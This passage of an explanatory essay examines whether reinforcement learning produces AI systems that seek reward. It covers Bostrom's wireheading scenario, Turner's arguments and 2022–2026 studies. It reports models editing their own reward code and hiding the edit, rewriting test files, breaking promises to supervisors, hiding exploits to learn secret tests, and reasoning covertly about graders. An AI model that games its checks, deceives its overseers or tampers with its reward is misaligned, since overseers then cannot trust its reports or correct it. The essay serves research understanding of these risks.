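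Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 12*, accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why clever robots would want to depose their masters. He is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Bostrom agrees, since he argues that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The AI in his wireheading scenario doesn't want power for its own sake, and takes it only because people might interfere with its reward.

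### The boat that never touched its score

Moynihan and Sandberg's main example from machine learning is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. In 2016 two researchers trained an agent to play the game and rewarded it for picking up items along a racecourse. The agent found a place where it could skid in a circle and collect items forever, and it never finished the race. The Next Web version calls this behaviour wireheading and treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms.

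But the boat earned its points by picking up items, as the rules allowed, without interfering with the scoring mechanism. The researchers had rewarded something other than winning. The article's other example, a kitchen robot, has the same problem. Its owner rewards it for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. A wireheading robot would change the recorded amount without touching the bottle.

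The two problems need different remedies. The researchers could have made circling pointless by rewarding the boat only for finishing the race, but a better scoring rule doesn't help against an agent that can enter its own score. The boat's behaviour also doesn't provide evidence for Bostrom's later steps, because an agent can learn to circle without knowing that it has a score or that somebody might switch it off.

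Kottke stretched the Lebowski theorem in a similar way. In a passage quoted in *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018), he introduced a list of AI agents that cheat at their tasks and called some of them the theorem "in action", though he conceded that they "didn't necessarily hack their reward functions". One paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. This was a very lazy way to play, but the game allows pausing, so the program didn't tamper with its reward.

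People conflate these cases because in each, a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, and because researchers themselves use "reward hacking" in more than one sense, as Alex Turner has pointed out. Tampering also doesn't have to involve rewriting code. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent tests whether its reward depends on the box or the camera by putting a piece of paper with a different number between them. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. The box still displays the right number and the code is unchanged, but the agent has tampered with the information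 that determines its reward, which the CoastRunners boat did not do.

### The headlines of September 2022

The paper behind that article had made news around the world a month earlier. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, covered it under the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". BGR's headline, "New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind", included the word "soon", although the explanation BGR quoted from Cohen concerned competition for energy and gave no timetable.

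Cohen and colleagues made a conditional argument. Cohen's summary of it began "Under the conditions we have identified" and called an existential catastrophe "not just possible, but likely". BroBible's article quotes the full sentence, but its headline, *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will 'Likely' Eliminate Humanity*, omits the condition. IFLScience's headline, *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible But Likely*, also uses only the second half of the sentence. Futurism's *We're Doomed* mentions only at the end that the conclusion holds only if the paper's assumptions do.

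Dropping the condition greatly changes the claim. Cohen counts six assumptions in the paper. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 per cent. Bostrom's claim is also conditional. He writes that it is "game over for humanity" if a superintelligence with one of his faulty goals gains a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a system.

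According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove the company's name from its headline. DeepMind said that the paper listed Hutter's DeepMind affiliation in "error" and that he had contributed only through his university post. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard refused because its policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors, and Hutter did work at DeepMind. The paper also still listed the affiliation at that point. As Vice describes them, neither request concerned the word "Will" in the headline, though Vice used "Could End Humanity" in the headline of this second article.

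The reporters were right that the researchers were alarmed. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter call each of their assumptions plausible and suggest that governments might ban agents that use a great deal of computation to plan far ahead in environments that include people. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen's essay for a prize competition, puts the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe above 35 per cent, given that somebody deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070.

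Cohen reached this figure by listing ways humanity might survive and giving each a deliberately generous probability. He allowed 20 per cent for governments successfully enforcing laws against dangerous agents, 28 per cent for a smaller group stopping them through surveillance or force, and only 3 per cent for almost nobody being careless without such laws. He then added the probabilities as if no two of these could occur together, which maximises the estimated chance of survival. The remaining way to survive was for everyone who built a dangerously advanced agent to build one that broke at least one of the paper's assumptions.

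## Whether training produces an AI that wants reward: the dispute since 2022

Bostrom supposes an AI whose final goal is its reward signal. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning, which uses reward to train neural networks, probably wouldn't produce "reward optimizers". He defined these as agents that get lots of reward and reliably prefer reward to a finished task when they can have only one. He expected this training to produce agents that mainly value other things.

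### What reward does during training

In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods the essay covers, the system takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to that action and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction that makes the action more likely, and R sets how far to move. The training program uses the reward. The network itself need not receive it as an input or contain any concept of it.

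Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends after work. You think that it will be fun to see your friends, that the shop is nearby, and that the slice in front of you is yours. The taste releases reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely next time. None of them was about reward. If you had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", your brain would strengthen that thought, and you would more often act in order to get reward. Turner agrees that this can lead to wireheading, but he thinks the most direct way for the process to start is for you to already be acting for the sake of reward.

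He makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot might work out what the button does and be able to press it itself. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more, but nothing in the robot's past has made it want that. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee becoming a machine that presses buttons and ignores trash. Bostrom's own thesis that agents protect their goals is therefore an argument against wireheading in this case.

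The essay originally made a stronger claim about the mechanism, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, saying it was not true in general. The revised text says only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which is enough to support the argument.

An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it. Also, if an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for going to red objects as for wanting reward.

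This answer works as long as the reward arrives exactly when it should. But graders make mistakes, and agents with different motives can then earn different amounts of reward. Suppose a faulty test rewards the wrong answer in 5 per cent of tasks. An agent that only wants to do the tasks properly can earn at most 95 per cent of the reward, while one that wants reward and can spot the faulty tests can earn all of it. Training could therefore favour the second agent.

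Some theorems also show that certain learning algorithms will find the behaviour with the most reward. Turner points out that by the same logic your brain would send you across the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough. The theorems require much more exploration than any real agent could survive, so they don't show that a real agent would discover wireheading.

### What is left of Bostrom's argument

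Turner doesn't dispute what an AI would do if it wanted reward above all. He writes in his 2022 essay that AIXI, the idealised learner that Ring and Orseau used, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. But he doesn't think AIXI resembles anything people will get by training. Bostrom's conditional argument survives this objection because he stipulates the goal. However, the argument doesn't show that reinforcement learning will give an AI that goal, and without an account of how it would, the scenario is a warning about a machine that people may never build.

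In a footnote, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarks that the trash-collecting AI would probably want control of the button even so, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. The trainers would lose control of the reward mechanism, as they do in Bostrom's scenario, but the AI would have no interest in a high signal, and anything it built afterwards would serve its other goals.

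The writer Gwern Branwen objected that many algorithms, and many capable systems, do optimise reward. This is clearest for systems that plan, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which predicts the rewards that different moves will lead to and searches for the best line of play. Reward therefore affects every decision MuZero makes, but it models only the game, so it cannot plan to tamper with whatever scores it. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. These include PPO, a common method for training language models. With that limit, the essay does not cover agents like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, which plans and tests hypotheses about what its reward depends on.

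Turner also concedes that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would probably take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main goals, though the pizza example gives little indication of how weak it would be.

### Turner's revised view

Language models later began to cheat on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his claim. He replied that it hadn't, because his claim was about wanting the reward signal itself, and a model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem is gaming the specification.

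He has nevertheless become less confident. In 2022 he argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to want it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He no longer endorses this argument for language models. They learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have the concept of reward, and training can strengthen any thoughts that use it. That text also includes claims that clever AIs chase reward, and the models may act accordingly once they take themselves to be clever AIs. He also now thinks that someone who wanted a language model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

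Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He says he would be proved wrong by a credible published result in which a system, given a clear choice, picks a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time, in diverse settings. The tendency must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

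That last condition makes the prediction quite safe. A model could choose every action for the reward it expected and still not count against the prediction, if it never tried to tamper. A second prediction is safer still, because a counterexample would also need evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from text about AI in the training data, such as the same result in a model trained without any such text.

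A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, won't settle the matter. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean doing well. It may be copying how AIs talk in its training text, or it may want the reward for some further purpose.

### Models that edit or award their own reward

Turner's main evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024 as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* reports that the model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and that in 7 of those it also altered a test that would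 have exposed the edit. Turner puts the number of edits at 8 in 33,000 trials, which is close to the smaller count. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

Turner is right that tampering was very rare, even at the higher figure, but it was real tampering, on a kind of task the model had not trained on. The model had no occasion to defend the altered reward afterwards, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether Bostrom's AI would expand.

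The grade inflation that Africa and Ting found is close to tampering, since the model controlled the number that set its reward, but the researchers gave it that control. The training rule is enough to explain the result, because high grades brought high rewards and so became more common, whether or not the model wanted anything.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the direct pressure on a model to inflate its own ratings. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, answered questions that were mostly about itself and then chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each answer. Training reinforced the answer by that amount but rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. In one run, the model awarded itself "a full Band 10/10" within its answers, a crude way of gaming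 the grader. Other runs drifted into claims of human-like feelings, love of the universe, party loyalty or hyphenated nonsense.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. Still, the variety is roughly what we would expect if Turner is right that training strengthens whatever answers happened to earn a high rating in a particular run. A model this small may also be unable to work out how to get more reward, even if it wanted to.

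### Models that side with the grader

A model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its output, will behave the same way as one that wants to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the new belief was true. They did not put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

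They made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other read the reverse. If the first copy then used comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, there would be a 50-point gap in the grader's favour. The choice of style is otherwise unimportant, so a large gap is hard to explain by code quality.

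Without the opposing preference, models infer that everyone agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported the law, so it used comprehensions.

The team checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

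They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, against users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

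The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The late-stage model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had read the reverse. The figures for an early stage were 40 and 24 per cent. Results were similar in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

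The late model already broke most such promises before it was given any of the documents, at a rate close to the 87 per cent, so the documents had not made an honest model lie. It stopped breaking them when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

This fits the study's definition of reward-seeking, which is acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account on OpenAI's blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) state that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Bostrom's AI has to be the first kind, because the second would have no reason to keep its reward high once the grader lost power over it. The second kind might still seize control to pursue its other goal.

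The 87 per cent result doesn't meet Turner's 70 per cent test either. His test requires the model to choose between reward and finishing the task, but here the model got its expected reward by finishing the task. It also didn't interfere with the grading process. Another example is closer to the choice Turner describes. A user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late-stage o3 model answers 4. The researchers chose that example by hand, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

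Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with weak checks. Both had learned to tamper with their reward by rewriting the test files that determined it. In the test of comprehensions versus loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to tamper seems to have come with a broader interest in what the grader rewards.

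Evidence from inside a model bears more directly on Turner's pizza example. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders during training without writing it down. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Thoughts about the grader were apparently helping the model earn reward, and Turner expects training to strengthen such thoughts when they do.

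In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. This is specification gaming, since the model tried to learn what the tests contained and did not alter the scoring. In August 2026 METR reported that agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored, which fits reward-seeking better than the expansion to protect reward that Bostrom described.

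The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the first attempt to find it elsewhere failed. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a poor setup on a new model could look like an absence of reward-seeking. It's also possible that Olmo's training didn't have this effect.

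### Why varied training might matter

In 2022, Turner had suggested one possible reason for such differences. If an agent trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens habits specific to it, but all of them could strengthen the habit of thinking about reward.

Some made-up numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that each round of training doubles the strength of whatever produced a success, and that thinking about reward starts out a thousand times weaker than the habits suited to each task. After 20 rounds on a single task, both have doubled 20 times, so their ratio hasn't changed. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each habit doubles only twice, while thinking about reward still doubles 20 times if it helps on every task. It has then gained a factor of 2¹⁸, about 262,000, relative to each habit, and is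 about 260 times stronger than any one of them.

*Physics of RL* develops an idea of this sort in a mathematical toy model. In the model, more varied training can make up for reward-seeking reasoning being rarer at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general framework for why traits spread during training. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

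A trait can also spread without contributing to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait correlates with success. In a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. If no available action showed the trait, it couldn't spread at all. Turner made much the same point about red objects, and the last result is also why it matters that language models have learned about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

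None of this favors reward-seeking in particular. "Do what the user asked" also works for both mazes and sonnets, and Turner's 2022 essay noted that a broad curriculum selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. In the example with the doublings, a general wish to be helpful would grow as fast as an interest in reward, and it might well start out stronger. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. A developer could test this by training two models on equally varied tasks, giving one many more faulty graders, and measuring both with Højmark's method.
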